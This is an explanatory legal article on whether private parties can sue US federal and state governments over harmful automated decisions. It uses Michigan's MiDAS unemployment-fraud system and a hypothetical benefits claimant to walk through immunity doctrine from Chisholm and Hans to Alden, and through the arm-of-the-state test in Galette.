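# Sovereign immunity and government AI: whether private parties can sue public bodies over automated decisions

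## What a person harmed by a government's automated decision can ask a court for

Sovereign immunity is the rule that a private party cannot sue a government unless that government has consented, or the Constitution or a valid statute removes the protection. In the United States it protects the federal government and the fifty states. The states' version, state immunity, is often called Eleventh Amendment immunity, after a 1795 amendment about suits in federal court, although the Supreme Court holds that the protection is broader than the amendment's text. The Court made state immunity a constitutional rule for federal courts in Hans v. Louisiana (1890) and for the states' own courts in Alden v. Maine (1999). The federal government's immunity has a different source and its own statutes.

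Judges developed these rules in disputes over unpaid bonds, withheld wages and the conduct of human officials. Public bodies now also use automated decision systems, which are software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person, whether through fixed rules or machine learning. Such a system may decide whether a disabled man keeps his home care, or flag an unemployment claim as possible fraud. When the output is wrong, the person may lose income or face an accusation.

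### How widely public bodies use such systems

No federal statute defines an automated administrative decision, according to Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman's legal survey *United States* (2026). The nearest thing to a count is the annual inventory of federal agencies' AI uses. Agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025 and labelled 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69% growth over 2024, across 41 agencies, while Government Executive reports 105% growth and 56 agencies. The 69% figure appears to be correct, because Government Executive calculates growth from a 2024 total of 1,757, whereas Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman report 2,133 from the published inventory.

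The high-impact label applies where AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called that definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of the listed uses directly concern claimants, such as the 17 at the Social Security Administration that support services and benefits processing. But the total is only a loose guide to the number of automated decision systems. It includes pilots and retired projects, and it omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. NASA's entry rose from 18 uses to 425 largely because the agency began to list research. Software that runs on if-then rules can also stop a payment, but it may never appear in an AI inventory.

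The evidence for states and cities is patchier. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that collects government contracts through public records requests, describes state and local systems that check eligibility, screen for fraud and verify identity. EPIC's *Government Use of AI* reports that 20 agencies in the District of Columbia use automated decision-making, and cites an audit of a commercial fraud-screening product that had wrongly flagged 600,000 eligible claimants.

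### Immunity, cause of action, court and remedy

A lawsuit over a government's automated decision can succeed only if the plaintiff has a good answer to each of four questions: whether the defendant is immune, whether she has a cause of action, which court can hear the case, and what remedy she wants.

Immunity depends on who the defendant is and what the plaintiff asks for, not on whether the decision was correct. A state can admit that its software wrongly cut off a woman's benefits and still be immune from her claim for money.

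A plaintiff who sues a defendant with no immunity still loses unless she has a cause of action, which is a legal rule that entitles her to sue over what happened. For violations of federal rights, the usual source is Section 1983 (42 U.S.C. § 1983), a federal statute that lets people sue those who committed the violation while acting under state authority. Section 1983 creates no rights itself, so the plaintiff must show that the Constitution or another federal law gives her the right. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan stressed in its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that the statute covers anyone who "subjects, or causes to be subjected" another person to the loss of a right. The word "causes" matters for software because the official who approved a rule may never have seen the file of the person to whom a computer applied it.

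The choice of court also matters, because a court will dismiss even a good claim if it was filed in the wrong place. A state may have consented to suit only in its own courts, and Congress sends certain money claims against the United States to a specialised court.

Damages are money that compensates for past harm. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A declaration states the parties' legal rights but orders nothing by itself. Much of immunity law depends on a distinction that doesn't match these three categories, between prospective relief, which is a court order that governs future conduct, and payment for harm already done. The same defendant can often be sued for prospective relief but not for payment.

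An official-capacity suit is in substance against the office and its government, even though the complaint names an official. If that official resigns, the successor becomes the defendant. In a personal-capacity suit, the plaintiff seeks damages from the official personally, even if the employer later pays them. The director of a benefits agency, for example, can be sued in both capacities in a single case, with different defences in each.

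### The right to notice and a hearing

Due process is the federal right that comes up most often when software ends a benefit. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment places the same limit on the federal government. If a statute entitles everyone who meets certain conditions to a payment, a person receiving that payment has a property interest in it.

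In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a welfare agency ends payments. The recipient must get timely notice with reasons, a chance to contest the evidence in person, and an impartial decision-maker. A year earlier, in Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp., the Court had required notice and a hearing before a creditor could garnish wages (take them directly from the employer).

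Not every benefit carries the full Goldberg hearing. Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) concerned disability payments, and there the Court accepted written procedures before the cut-off with a full hearing afterwards. It also set the test that courts still use, which weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
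- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

An error rate bears directly on the second of these, so evidence of how often a system is wrong can matter even to a claimant who cannot explain how it works. But the right is to a fair procedure, so an agency that gives clear notice and a real hearing, and then reaches the wrong answer, has usually not violated it.

### MiDAS

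Michigan's experience with unemployment benefits shows how an automated system can go wrong at each of these steps. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on 1 October 2013. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from a later suit over MiDAS in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes in detail how the system worked.

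MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported for each quarter with the weeks in which a person had drawn benefits. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the program divided them equally over all 13 weeks. Suppose a man earned $3,900 in the first three weeks of a quarter, lost his job, and truthfully reported no income for the next ten. MiDAS would credit him with $300 in every week, so his honest reports would look false. This averaging figured in 72% of the fraud findings that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed in early 2017, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

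A mismatch triggered a questionnaire. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, and then why they had believed they were entitled to them, with eight answers to choose from. Three answers led straight to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the person had answered no to the first question: "I needed the money", and two stating that someone else had filed the claim or the regular report. Anyone who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, was also found by default to have committed fraud.

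Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched back six years, so it often sent the form to people who had long since stopped claiming benefits. It posted the form to online accounts they no longer checked, with a generic email that did not mention fraud, or mailed it to old addresses, even after mail to those addresses had been returned. Michigan law required proof of an intentional and material misrepresentation, but MiDAS could not determine intent.

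The court wrote in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC* that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", which are chains of if-then rules. The agency wrote the rules and a contractor, Fast Enterprises, coded them. A second contractor, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended the wage averaging but had also advised that an examiner review each recommended decision.

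After a finding of fraud, the program sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither mentioned the other. It also demanded the overpaid benefits, a penalty, and interest at 1% a month. The penalty was twice the overpayment, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. The person had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency intercepted state and federal tax refunds and, if those did not cover the debt, garnished wages. It charged one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties, and collected $5,983.71 from the refunds and wages of another, Kristen Mendyk. Cahoo also alleged that she lost her home after the agency refused her new benefits, according to the *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

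The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned the director that the system was producing too many. The next month, a federal Labor Department official told the director that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system".

In 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 fraud findings. It overturned 20,965 of those it reviewed (93%) and upheld 1,462, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Court opinions credit the 93% figure to an audit by Michigan's Auditor General, but press reports from the time, including one by FOX 17 (2016), describe a review by the agency itself. The Auditor General's April 2016 audit instead covered the agency's failure to gather supporting information and to give claimants facts and reasons.

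The 93% applies only to cases that the computer decided. In a fuller review in 2017, the agency reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The computer had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85% of them, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, a report from SBAM, the state's small business association. By subtraction, the agency also reversed somewhat more than 40% of the cases in which staff were involved, which is not very surprising because staff applied the same logic trees as the computer.

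How much of the work was automated remains in dispute. The agency estimated in litigation that only about 14.8% of determinations were "auto-adjudicated", which is hard to reconcile with the 40,195, and the court noted that the parties did not use the term consistently. The plaintiffs estimated that about 67,000 people were involved, while the 2017 review covered 49,910. By the time the State of Michigan published *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019), nearly 40,000 residents had received refunds totaling more than $20.8 million. A refund returns the money the agency took but does not compensate for an eviction or a bankruptcy, and people accused of fraud through MiDAS went on to sue the state, its officials and its contractors.

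### A claimant to follow

Take a hypothetical woman whose losses resemble theirs. Twenty weeks ago, an error in a scoring system stopped her $400-a-week benefit. She had no notice of the reason and no hearing beforehand, and the payments have not resumed. The government has also seized her $1,500 tax refund to recover benefits it wrongly believes it overpaid. She fell behind on the rent, and her landlord evicted her. She could ask a court for any of the following.

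| What she wants | Amount | Kind of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Her payments restarted | $400 a week from now on | Injunction, prospective |
| A ruling that the cut-off was unlawful | None | Declaration |
| The missed payments | $8,000 | Money for the past |
| Her tax refund | $1,500 | Money for the past |
| Compensation for the eviction | Whatever loss she can prove | Damages |

Each week without an order turns another $400 of future payments, which courts can often grant, into arrears, which immunity often bars her from recovering. If a judge takes a year to restart the payments, the arrears will grow from $8,000 to $28,800. The following sections keep her facts the same and change only the defendant.

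## What Hans v. Louisiana and Alden v. Maine decided, and on what argument

If the woman whose benefits stopped sues the state itself, Hans bars her from federal court, and Alden lets the state bar her federal claims from its own courts, unless one of a few exceptions applies. Neither rule appears in the Constitution's text. Both depend on an argument about what Americans understood when they ratified it in 1788, and the justices in Alden split five to four over that argument. The dispute over states' immunity began with an unpaid bill from the Revolutionary War.

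### Chisholm and the Eleventh Amendment

In 1777 Robert Farquhar, a merchant in Charleston, South Carolina, sold goods to Georgia's army. He died the next year, and in 1791 his executor, Alexander Chisholm, sued Georgia for the debt, according to the legal database vLex's entry on *Chisholm v. Georgia*. Georgia replied that nobody could force a sovereign state to appear as a defendant. Justice James Iredell and a district judge heard the case together and agreed that they had no jurisdiction. Chisholm filed a new suit in the Supreme Court in 1792, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

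The plaintiff in *Chisholm v. Georgia* (1793) relied on the text of Article III of the Constitution, which defines the power of the federal courts and covers controversies "between a State and Citizens of another State". Georgia's side took this to mean only cases in which the state was the plaintiff. Four of the five U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed, with Justice Iredell dissenting. Article III also covers controversies between two states, where one has to be the defendant, so "between" could not have the narrow meaning. Two justices in the majority, James Wilson and Chief Justice John Jay, went further and argued that American states had not inherited a king's immunity, because sovereignty had passed to the people.

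The states owed large war debts, and the ruling alarmed them. Justice Anthony Kennedy described the uproar two centuries later in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alden v. Maine* (1999). Georgia's House of Representatives passed a bill to hang anyone who enforced the judgment. A proposal to amend the Constitution reached Congress the day after the decision. The version that became the Eleventh Amendment passed the Senate 23 to 2 and the House 81 to 9.

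Under the Eleventh Amendment, federal judicial power "shall not be construed to extend to any suit in law or equity" that people from another state, or the citizens or subjects of a foreign country, bring against a state. This wording is narrow. It applies only to federal courts, and it leaves out admiralty, the law of shipping, which was traditionally separate from both law and equity. It also covers only plaintiffs from outside the state, so it doesn't apply to a Georgian who sues Georgia, or to the benefits claimant, who almost certainly lives in the state that runs her program.

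### Hans v. Louisiana

Louisiana issued bonds in 1874 and amended its constitution to promise that it would never impair them. In 1879 it adopted a new constitution that cancelled the interest due on 1 January 1880 and moved the taxes collected for that interest into the general budget. Hans, a Louisiana citizen who held some of the interest coupons, sued the state in federal court for $87,500. He relied on the federal Constitution's ban on state laws impairing the obligation of contracts.

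The trial court dismissed the suit, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed in Hans v. Louisiana. Justice Joseph Bradley conceded that Hans had read the Eleventh Amendment correctly ("It is true the Amendment does so read") but ruled against him. He reasoned that if Hans could sue, Louisianans could sue Louisiana in federal court over a federal right while Texans could not, and they could bring suits there that the state did not allow in its own courts. Bradley also quoted Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Marshall, who had assured the public before the Constitution was ratified that individuals would not be able to sue a state against its will. Finally, he thought it "almost an absurdity on its face" that the states would have adopted the Amendment if Congress had added a proviso preserving suits by a state's own citizens under federal law.

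Bradley also gave a statutory reason. The 1875 statute that let federal trial courts hear federal claims made their jurisdiction "concurrent with the courts of the several States", and state courts could not hear a suit against an unconsenting state. If the decision rested on that reason alone, Congress could have let people like Hans sue in federal court by amending the statute. But Bradley presented it as an additional reason, and later justices have treated the historical argument as the basis of the decision.

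Bradley did not defend the rule as good policy, writing, "It is enough for us to declare its existence." He added that although a court could not make the state perform its contracts, it could refuse to give effect to a state law that destroyed rights people already held. Later law built on this qualification.

### Seminole Tribe v. Florida

*Hans* left open whether Congress could abrogate a state's immunity, meaning remove it without the state's consent, by saying so clearly in a statute. In *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989), five justices voted to allow this under Congress's power over interstate commerce, though they did not agree on a reason. The Court overruled that decision in *Seminole Tribe of Florida v. Florida* (1996).

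A 1988 statute required states to negotiate in good faith with Indian tribes that wanted to run casinos, and let a tribe sue a state that refused. The Seminole Tribe sued Florida in 1991. Congress had plainly meant to permit the suit, so the question was whether it had the power. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for five justices, held that it did not. He read state immunity as a limit on the judicial power that Article III gives to federal courts, and reasoned that Congress cannot expand that power by using its ordinary legislative powers under Article I, including those over commerce and Indian tribes. He accepted one exception, for laws that enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, because that amendment came later than both Article III and the Eleventh Amendment and altered the balance they had struck.

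Rehnquist also rejected the argument that immunity did not apply because the tribe wanted only an order to negotiate, not money. If a plaintiff names the state as the defendant, immunity bars the suit whatever she asks for. The benefits claimant therefore cannot sue the state even for an order restarting her $400 a week, and has to sue someone else, usually an official.

But Rehnquist's argument was about the jurisdiction of federal courts. State courts do not get their power from Article III, so a plaintiff with a federal claim could still try suing in state court.

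### Alden v. Maine

A group of probation officers sued Maine in federal court in 1992 for overtime pay under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, plus the extra damages the Act adds to unpaid wages. A federal judge ruled that the Act covered them to some extent, but the federal courts dismissed the case after the U.S. Supreme Court decided Seminole Tribe. The officers filed it again in state court, as the Act expressly allowed. Maine's courts dismissed it too, and the Supreme Court affirmed.

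Maine never denied that the Act bound it. By the time of the decision it was paying such officers overtime, but it had not paid them for the earlier years. The claimant's state could likewise repair its scoring system, restart her payments, and keep the $8,000 it had failed to pay.

Kennedy's argument for the majority has four premises:

1. Before the Constitution, each state was immune from private suits to which it had not consented.
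2. Ratification left that immunity in place, except where the states surrendered it in the "plan of the Convention", meaning the constitutional design itself.
3. The Eleventh Amendment restored this understanding after Chisholm had upset it. The Amendment did not create the immunity, so its wording does not mark the immunity's limits.
4. Article I gives Congress no power to override the immunity, whether the suit is in a federal court or in the state's own courts.

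A critic can reject Alden without refuting all four premises. If the Amendment created the immunity, then its words limit the immunity, and both Hans and Alden were wrong. If only the last premise fails, states remain immune until Congress decides otherwise, and the probation officers' suit in Alden could have gone ahead.

Kennedy also placed the burden of proof on those who claimed that Congress could subject states to private suits in their own courts. Congress had this power only if there was "compelling evidence" that the states had surrendered their immunity to Congress. The evidence from the 1780s is thin, so the outcome depended heavily on who bore the burden.

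### Immunity before 1788

Kennedy began with English law, under which nobody could sue the Crown in its own courts without its consent. William Blackstone, the leading authority on English law for the founding generation, wrote that no court could have jurisdiction over the king. Kennedy concluded that this doctrine was "universal in the States" when they ratified the Constitution. He relied partly on Iredell, who had written in Chisholm that no state then had a procedure for forcing the state to pay money.

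Justice David Souter, dissenting for four justices, gave good reasons to think "universal" is too strong. The colonies had no immunity of their own, because English law reserved it for the Crown. The charters of Massachusetts, Connecticut, Rhode Island and Georgia provided that the colony's governing corporation could sue and be sued, and Connecticut and Rhode Island kept their charters as constitutions after independence. Virginia and New York passed statutes that let people with money claims against the state petition a court. Pennsylvania offered such people a jury trial from 1785. Kennedy replied that a state needs a statute permitting suits only if it is otherwise immune. That is a fair answer about Virginia and New York, but it is weak for Connecticut and Rhode Island because they had continued as bodies that people could sue.

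Souter did not dispute that most states were immune in their own courts, but he disputed what kind of rule this was. If immunity was part of the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, then a legislature could change it, and Congress could do so on any subject within its powers. Some older writers had instead derived immunity from natural law, reasoning that every sovereign is immune because a lawmaker cannot be bound by its own law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave a version of that theory in Kawananakoa v. Polyblank (1907), writing that nobody can have a legal right against "the authority that makes the law on which the right depends". In Souter's view, Maine should lose under this theory too, because the overtime law was made by Congress, not Maine.

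Kennedy called this a false choice, because the right to a jury trial also came from the common law and Congress cannot repeal it by statute. Souter answered that the founders put the right to a jury in the text of the Constitution but did not do the same for immunity. Souter's argument is stronger. Kennedy's comparison shows that a common-law rule can become a constitutional one, but he still needs the history of ratification to show that immunity did.

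### What ratification changed

His strongest evidence comes from Hamilton. Opponents of the Constitution had warned that Article III would let creditors sue the states in federal court. Hamilton replied in The Federalist No. 81 that it was "inherent in the nature of sovereignty not to be amenable" to an individual's suit without consent, and that the states would keep this protection unless the plan of the convention took it away. At Virginia's ratifying convention, Madison denied that individuals could call a state into court, and Marshall agreed. The New York and Rhode Island conventions stated the same understanding in their ratification documents.

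Souter cited founders who thought Article III allowed suits against states. Edmund Randolph, who later argued Chisholm's case before the Supreme Court, told the Virginia convention that the article's words removed any doubt that a state could be a defendant. James Wilson told Pennsylvania's convention that a citizen in a dispute with another state should have a tribunal where both stood on an equal footing. Virginia and North Carolina proposed amendments that would have deleted the clause about suits between a state and another state's citizens, which they would have had little reason to do if everyone thought the clause was harmless. Kennedy answered that those amendments would have cut back almost all federal jurisdiction, and that nothing connected them to immunity in particular.

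Nearly all of this evidence is about state debts and federal courts. The ratifiers said almost nothing about whether Congress could let people bring federal claims in a state's own courts. Kennedy took their silence to mean that nobody thought a state's immunity in its own courts was in danger. He reasoned that the Constitution's opponents had vivid imaginations and would have objected if they had seen a threat. Souter thought the ratifiers were silent because nobody had imagined Congress regulating a state's dealings with its own employees.

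Both explanations fit the record. I would call the evidence nearly even, but the compelling-evidence burden means the states win a tie. Kennedy took that burden from Blatchford v. Native Village of Noatak (1991), a case about tribes suing states in federal court, so the burden already favored the states when the Court took up the new question.

### Whether the Eleventh Amendment restored the law or changed it

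For the third premise, Kennedy relied on the speed of the Amendment's adoption, the lopsided votes for it, and its use of the word "construed." An earlier draft would have declared that the judicial power did not extend to such suits. The final text forbids courts to construe the power as extending to them, which suggests that Congress was correcting a misreading of Article III. Kennedy also took Congress's refusal to make an exception for claims under treaties as a sign that it understood immunity to cover more than claims under state law.

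Justice John Marshall Harlan, who took part in Hans, rejected this history. He agreed that Hans could not sue Louisiana, but he wrote in a short concurrence that Chisholm rested on "a sound interpretation of the Constitution as that instrument then was". If he was right, the Amendment changed the law rather than restoring it. His concurrence only partly supports the critics, though, because he voted against Hans and never explained how an amendment that changed the law could protect Louisiana from a plaintiff its text does not cover.

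Souter found others from the 1790s who shared Harlan's view of Chisholm. In 1798 Pennsylvania's chief justice recalled that when Congress set up the federal courts, "the opinion prevailed that States might be sued". New York lost a jury trial in the Supreme Court and paid the verdict. Newspaper writers and a committee of the Delaware Senate defended the Chisholm decision. Kennedy replied that the votes in Congress showed such people were a small minority.

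Those votes are good evidence of what Congress wanted in 1794, but weaker evidence of what people had understood in 1788. Kennedy quoted the legal scholar David Currie, who wrote that either the Court had missed the original understanding or "the country had changed its collective mind most rapidly". Kennedy found the second possibility unlikely. But states suddenly facing lawsuits over their war debts had an obvious reason to change their minds quickly.

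The wording raises a separate problem. Parasharami (2015), in *Immunity as an Essential Element of Statehood*, a law-review comment on Alden, notes that on its face the Amendment looks like "a narrow jurisdictional bar". If its drafters meant to restore a general immunity, why did they mention only out-of-state and foreign plaintiffs? The Court has upheld state immunity again and again in suits that the words do not reach:

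| Suit against a state | Why it falls outside the text | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| By the state's own citizen | Plaintiff is not from another state or country | Hans v. Louisiana (1890) |
| By a federally chartered corporation | Plaintiff is not a citizen of another state | Smith v. Reeves (1900) |
| Under admiralty law | Not a suit "in law or equity" | Ex parte New York (1921) |
| By a foreign nation | Plaintiff is a country, not its citizen or subject | Principality of Monaco v. Mississippi (1934) |
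| By an Indian tribe | Plaintiff is neither a citizen nor a foreign subject | Blatchford v. Native Village of Noatak (1991) |
| In the state's own courts | Not an exercise of federal judicial power | Alden v. Maine (1999) |

The majority answers that the drafters dealt with the only clauses anyone had complained about. In Seminole Tribe, Rehnquist added that the lower federal courts had no general power to hear claims under federal law until 1875, so in 1794 there was little reason to think about a plaintiff like Hans. This explains the omission well, but it does not show what the drafters would have done about such a plaintiff. Bradley was certain on that point, but he was guessing.

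Some conservatives were uneasy about this too. In *Blind to Text, Unfaithful to Principle*, an exchange for the Federalist Society, Duffy and Thomas Gede, who had worked on California's brief in support of Florida, debated whether Rehnquist's dismissal of "blind reliance upon the text" can be squared with textualism and originalism, which the society's members tend to favor. More recently, the law professors William Baude and Stephen Sachs argued in *The Misunderstood Eleventh Amendment* (2021) that both camps have merged two rules. They argued that the Amendment means what it says and covers only plaintiffs from elsewhere, while an older common-law immunity survived alongside it and protects an unwilling state from other private plaintiffs as well. That theory would allow the result in Hans without stretching the text, but it depends on the first two of Kennedy's premises as much as his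 own argument did.

### Congress's powers under Article I

Kennedy accepted that federal law is supreme, but only when Congress acts within its powers, so supremacy alone could not show that Congress had the power to authorize suits against unwilling states in their own courts. The early Congresses passed many statutes for state courts to enforce, but he found none that authorized such suits. He also thought it would be odd for Congress to have more power over state courts than over federal courts, where it cannot authorize these suits. He also appealed to the states' dignity, their treasuries and their accountability to their voters.

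Souter thought the question was almost settled before the case began, because Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority (1985) had allowed Congress to make states pay minimum wages and overtime, and Maine did not challenge that. He argued that Maine is not the sovereign on that subject. It runs courts that hear all kinds of cases, and the Constitution requires state judges to apply federal law. He thought the lack of early statutes proved little, because for long stretches of American history judges and legislators doubted that Congress could regulate state employment at all. He replied to Kennedy that the Court had itself created the odd result that worried him when it decided Seminole Tribe, and was now using one mistake to justify another.

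The Court in Alden also had to account for Hilton v. South Carolina Public Railways Commission (1991), which had allowed an injured worker to sue a state-owned railway in state court under a federal statute because "the Eleventh Amendment does not apply in state courts". Kennedy wrote both opinions. In Alden he explained that the railway had never claimed immunity, that the Court in Hilton had been following an older decision on which people had come to rely, and that the quoted statement was true only of the Amendment's literal words. The first two points are reasonable distinctions, but the third depends on accepting that the immunity is wider than the text, which was the point in dispute.

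Kennedy and Souter also disagreed about what remedy the officers would still have. Kennedy observed that the United States could have sued Maine on their behalf but had not sent "even a single attorney". Souter replied that the states had about 4.7 million employees and that the Labor Department could never bring all their cases. He is surely right, and it is hard to imagine the federal government suing a state over one woman's $8,000 in missed benefits.

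Souter predicted that the majority's doctrine would prove "as indefensible, and probably as fleeting" as the Court's early twentieth-century campaign against economic regulation. The doctrine has survived for 27 years, but the fourth premise now has exceptions. The Court has found that the states surrendered their immunity in bankruptcy matters (Central Virginia Community College v. Katz, 2006), when a company takes land under federal authority (PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey, 2021), and under Congress's military powers (Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety, 2022). None of these exceptions helps a person who has lost an ordinary state benefit.

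### The limits on state immunity

Immunity does not release a state from its duty to obey federal law. It restricts who can take the state to court. In Part III of the Alden opinion, Kennedy set out the ways in which courts can still enforce that duty:

1. A state can consent to suit. Many states have done so by statute for particular kinds of claims, and the federal government can also seek a state's consent, for example as a condition of federal money.
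2. Congress can authorise private suits against states when it validly enforces the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts the states directly and is the source of the claimant's right to due process.
3. The United States can sue a state, and so can another state. Kennedy thought a federal suit differs in kind from a private one because federal officials must take political responsibility for each case they bring.
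4. Immunity protects states and not lesser bodies such as cities, counties and most school boards. The exception is an arm of the state, a body so much part of the state that it shares the state's immunity.
5. People can bring some suits against state officers. A court can order an officer to stop violating federal law, under the rule of Ex parte Young (1908), and it can award damages that come from the officer's own pocket.

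Kennedy treated the second and third items as forms of consent too. The states gave this consent when they ratified the original Constitution or its later amendments, and they do not have to give it again in each case.

The following sections apply the limits in this list to automated decisions. The woman who loses against the state may win an order against the director of its benefits agency, and if a city ran the program, she could sue the city. Judges wrote the conditions in some of these limits with people in mind. For example, damages from an officer require conduct "fairly attributable to the officer himself", which is harder to establish when software issued the decision.

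### The federal government's immunity

This history does not settle whether someone can sue a federal agency. The Eleventh Amendment protects "one of the United States", meaning a single state. It does not mention the national government, and no other clause gives the national government immunity. Judges adopted federal immunity from English practice and treated it as settled from early on. In Cohens v. Virginia (1821), which Bradley quoted in Hans, Marshall called it the "universally received opinion" that nobody could sue the United States.

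Explanations for the rule have varied. Article III covers controversies to which the United States is a party, so the reasoning of Chisholm might have exposed the federal government to suit as well as Georgia. Jay held back from that conclusion because courts rely on the executive branch to carry out their judgments and could hardly use it to collect money from itself. In United States v. Lee (1882), the Court admitted it was difficult to see "on what solid foundation of principle" the exemption rested.

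Hans and Alden therefore apply to the federal government only by analogy. Bradley cited an earlier statement that neither a state nor the United States can be sued without its consent. Kennedy reasoned that since the federal government is immune in its own courts, the states should have a "reciprocal privilege" in theirs. Both justices started from federal immunity to argue about the states, and neither case decided how far that immunity extends.

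Most of Kennedy's reasoning doesn't carry over to suits against federal agencies. He had to decide whether Congress could remove a state's immunity. When the defendant is a federal agency, Congress is deciding whether to allow suits against its own government, and it has often allowed them, as in the Federal Tort Claims Act. Someone harmed by software at the Social Security Administration can look for a statute in which Congress consented to her kind of claim, without arguing about the ratification debates.

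## Which public bodies share a state's immunity

State immunity also covers any body that counts as an arm of the state. A state's benefits department or police force almost always qualifies. Cities, counties and most school districts do not qualify, although they also use software to make decisions about people. The hard cases are the separate organizations that legislatures create to do public work, such as transit corporations and universities.

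A body's status also decides whether anyone can sue it under Section 1983. That statute allows suits only against a "person", and the Supreme Court held in Will v. Michigan Department of State Police (1989) that states and arms of the state are not persons under it. An arm of the state therefore cannot be held liable for damages under Section 1983, even in a court where it has no immunity.

### The test in Galette

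In 2017 a New Jersey Transit bus hit Jeffrey Colt as he crossed a street in Manhattan. A year later in Philadelphia, another hit a car in which Cedric Galette was a passenger. Each man sued the New Jersey Transit Corporation for negligence in his own state's courts, and the corporation claimed New Jersey's immunity. New York's highest court used a three-factor test and let Colt's suit proceed, while Pennsylvania's used a six-factor test and dismissed Galette's. In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court resolved the conflict in *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation*, holding unanimously that the corporation was not an arm of the state.

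Under Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion, the answer depends on whether the state set the body up as a piece of its own government or as a separate legal person. Courts decide that by looking at state law:

1. The clearest sign of independence is that the state created a corporation with the usual corporate powers to sue and be sued, hold property, make contracts and incur debt.
2. If the law obliges the state treasury to pay judgments against the body, the body is more likely to be an arm. A state's habit of subsidizing it, or an expectation that the state would pay if necessary, counts for much less.
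3. Courts may consider how far the state controls the body, but only with caution, because a state ultimately controls everything it creates, including its cities.

New Jersey's statute made the corporation a "body corporate and politic" and provided that its debts were not the state's. But the governor could veto any board action, and over 35 years the state had supplied between 15% and 46% of the operating budget. Sotomayor thought neither the veto nor the funding changed the result. Twenty-three states asked the Court to accept whatever label a state chooses, which here was "instrumentality of the State". She replied that the same statute also called the corporation a "body corporate", so a court would still have to decide which label counted.

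She also rejected the argument that the corporation was immune because it did essential government work. Cities do such work too, and they do not share a state's immunity. A separate body that decides who receives benefits is therefore not immune just because those decisions are important.

### How Galette changed the earlier cases

In Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle (1977), a teacher sued an Ohio school board that had not renewed his contract. The Supreme Court held that the board did not share the state's immunity because it was "more like a county or city" than an arm of the state. Although the board received significant state money, Ohio law classed it as a political subdivision and let it levy taxes and issue bonds. The Court did not say which of these facts mattered most, so lower courts drew up their own lists of factors. As a result, according to National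 Law Review's *Supreme Court Recalibrates Sovereign Immunity for State-Created Entities* (2026), the same type of body could be immune in one federal circuit but not another.

In Hess v. Port Authority Trans-Hudson Corporation (1994), injured railway workers sued a subsidiary of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. Both governors could veto the Authority's actions, but it paid its own debts, and the Court denied it immunity. The Court asked whether the two states had to bear those debts "both legally and practically". New Jersey Transit relied on the word "practically" to argue that the state subsidies it received should count. Sotomayor read Hess as a case about legal liability. That makes the test easier to apply, because a lawyer can usually find out from a statute who owes a judgment, but nobody could say what percentage of state funding would be enough.

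Galette's holding concerns immunity in another state's courts. But Sotomayor took the test from federal-court cases, including Mt. Healthy and Hess, and her reasoning does not depend on which court hears the suit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the test to a Section 1983 suit in federal court. Tallman (2026), in *Nilsen v. University of Washington*, held that Galette had changed the weight of the factors in the circuit's existing test but had not replaced them. Other circuits need not follow that decision, but they are unlikely to keep a different test for federal court.

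The plaintiffs in Nilsen were employees the university had dismissed under a COVID-19 vaccine mandate. In 1863 the legislature of Washington Territory had created a university as a "body corporate and politic" that could sue and be sued. After statehood, an 1890 act established the present university and left those words out. State law now treats it as a state agency. Tallman found the evidence about who pays the university's judgments neutral, because they are paid from a fund that the university holds but that may still be state money. The university won mainly because of its legal form, and it might well have lost under its 1863 charter.

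### Cities, counties and school districts

The Supreme Court decided Lincoln County v. Luning in 1890, on the same day it ruled against Hans. Luning was also suing over unpaid bonds, but his bonds came from a Nevada county, and he won. The Court treated the county as a corporation legally separate from Nevada, and cities and counties have had no state immunity since. A county generally pays its own judgments, so a suit against it doesn't make the state a debtor. The distinction can look artificial, though, because a state may abolish its counties and often has them carry out its programs.

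Most school districts also lack the state's immunity. California's have been an exception since 1992, and the Ninth Circuit (2017) reaffirmed their immunity after the state changed how it paid for schools. *Sovereign Immunity*, from the California School Boards Association (CSBA), calls this "longstanding precedent". But that precedent depended heavily on the state's role in school funding, which counts for little after Galette, so the exception may not last.

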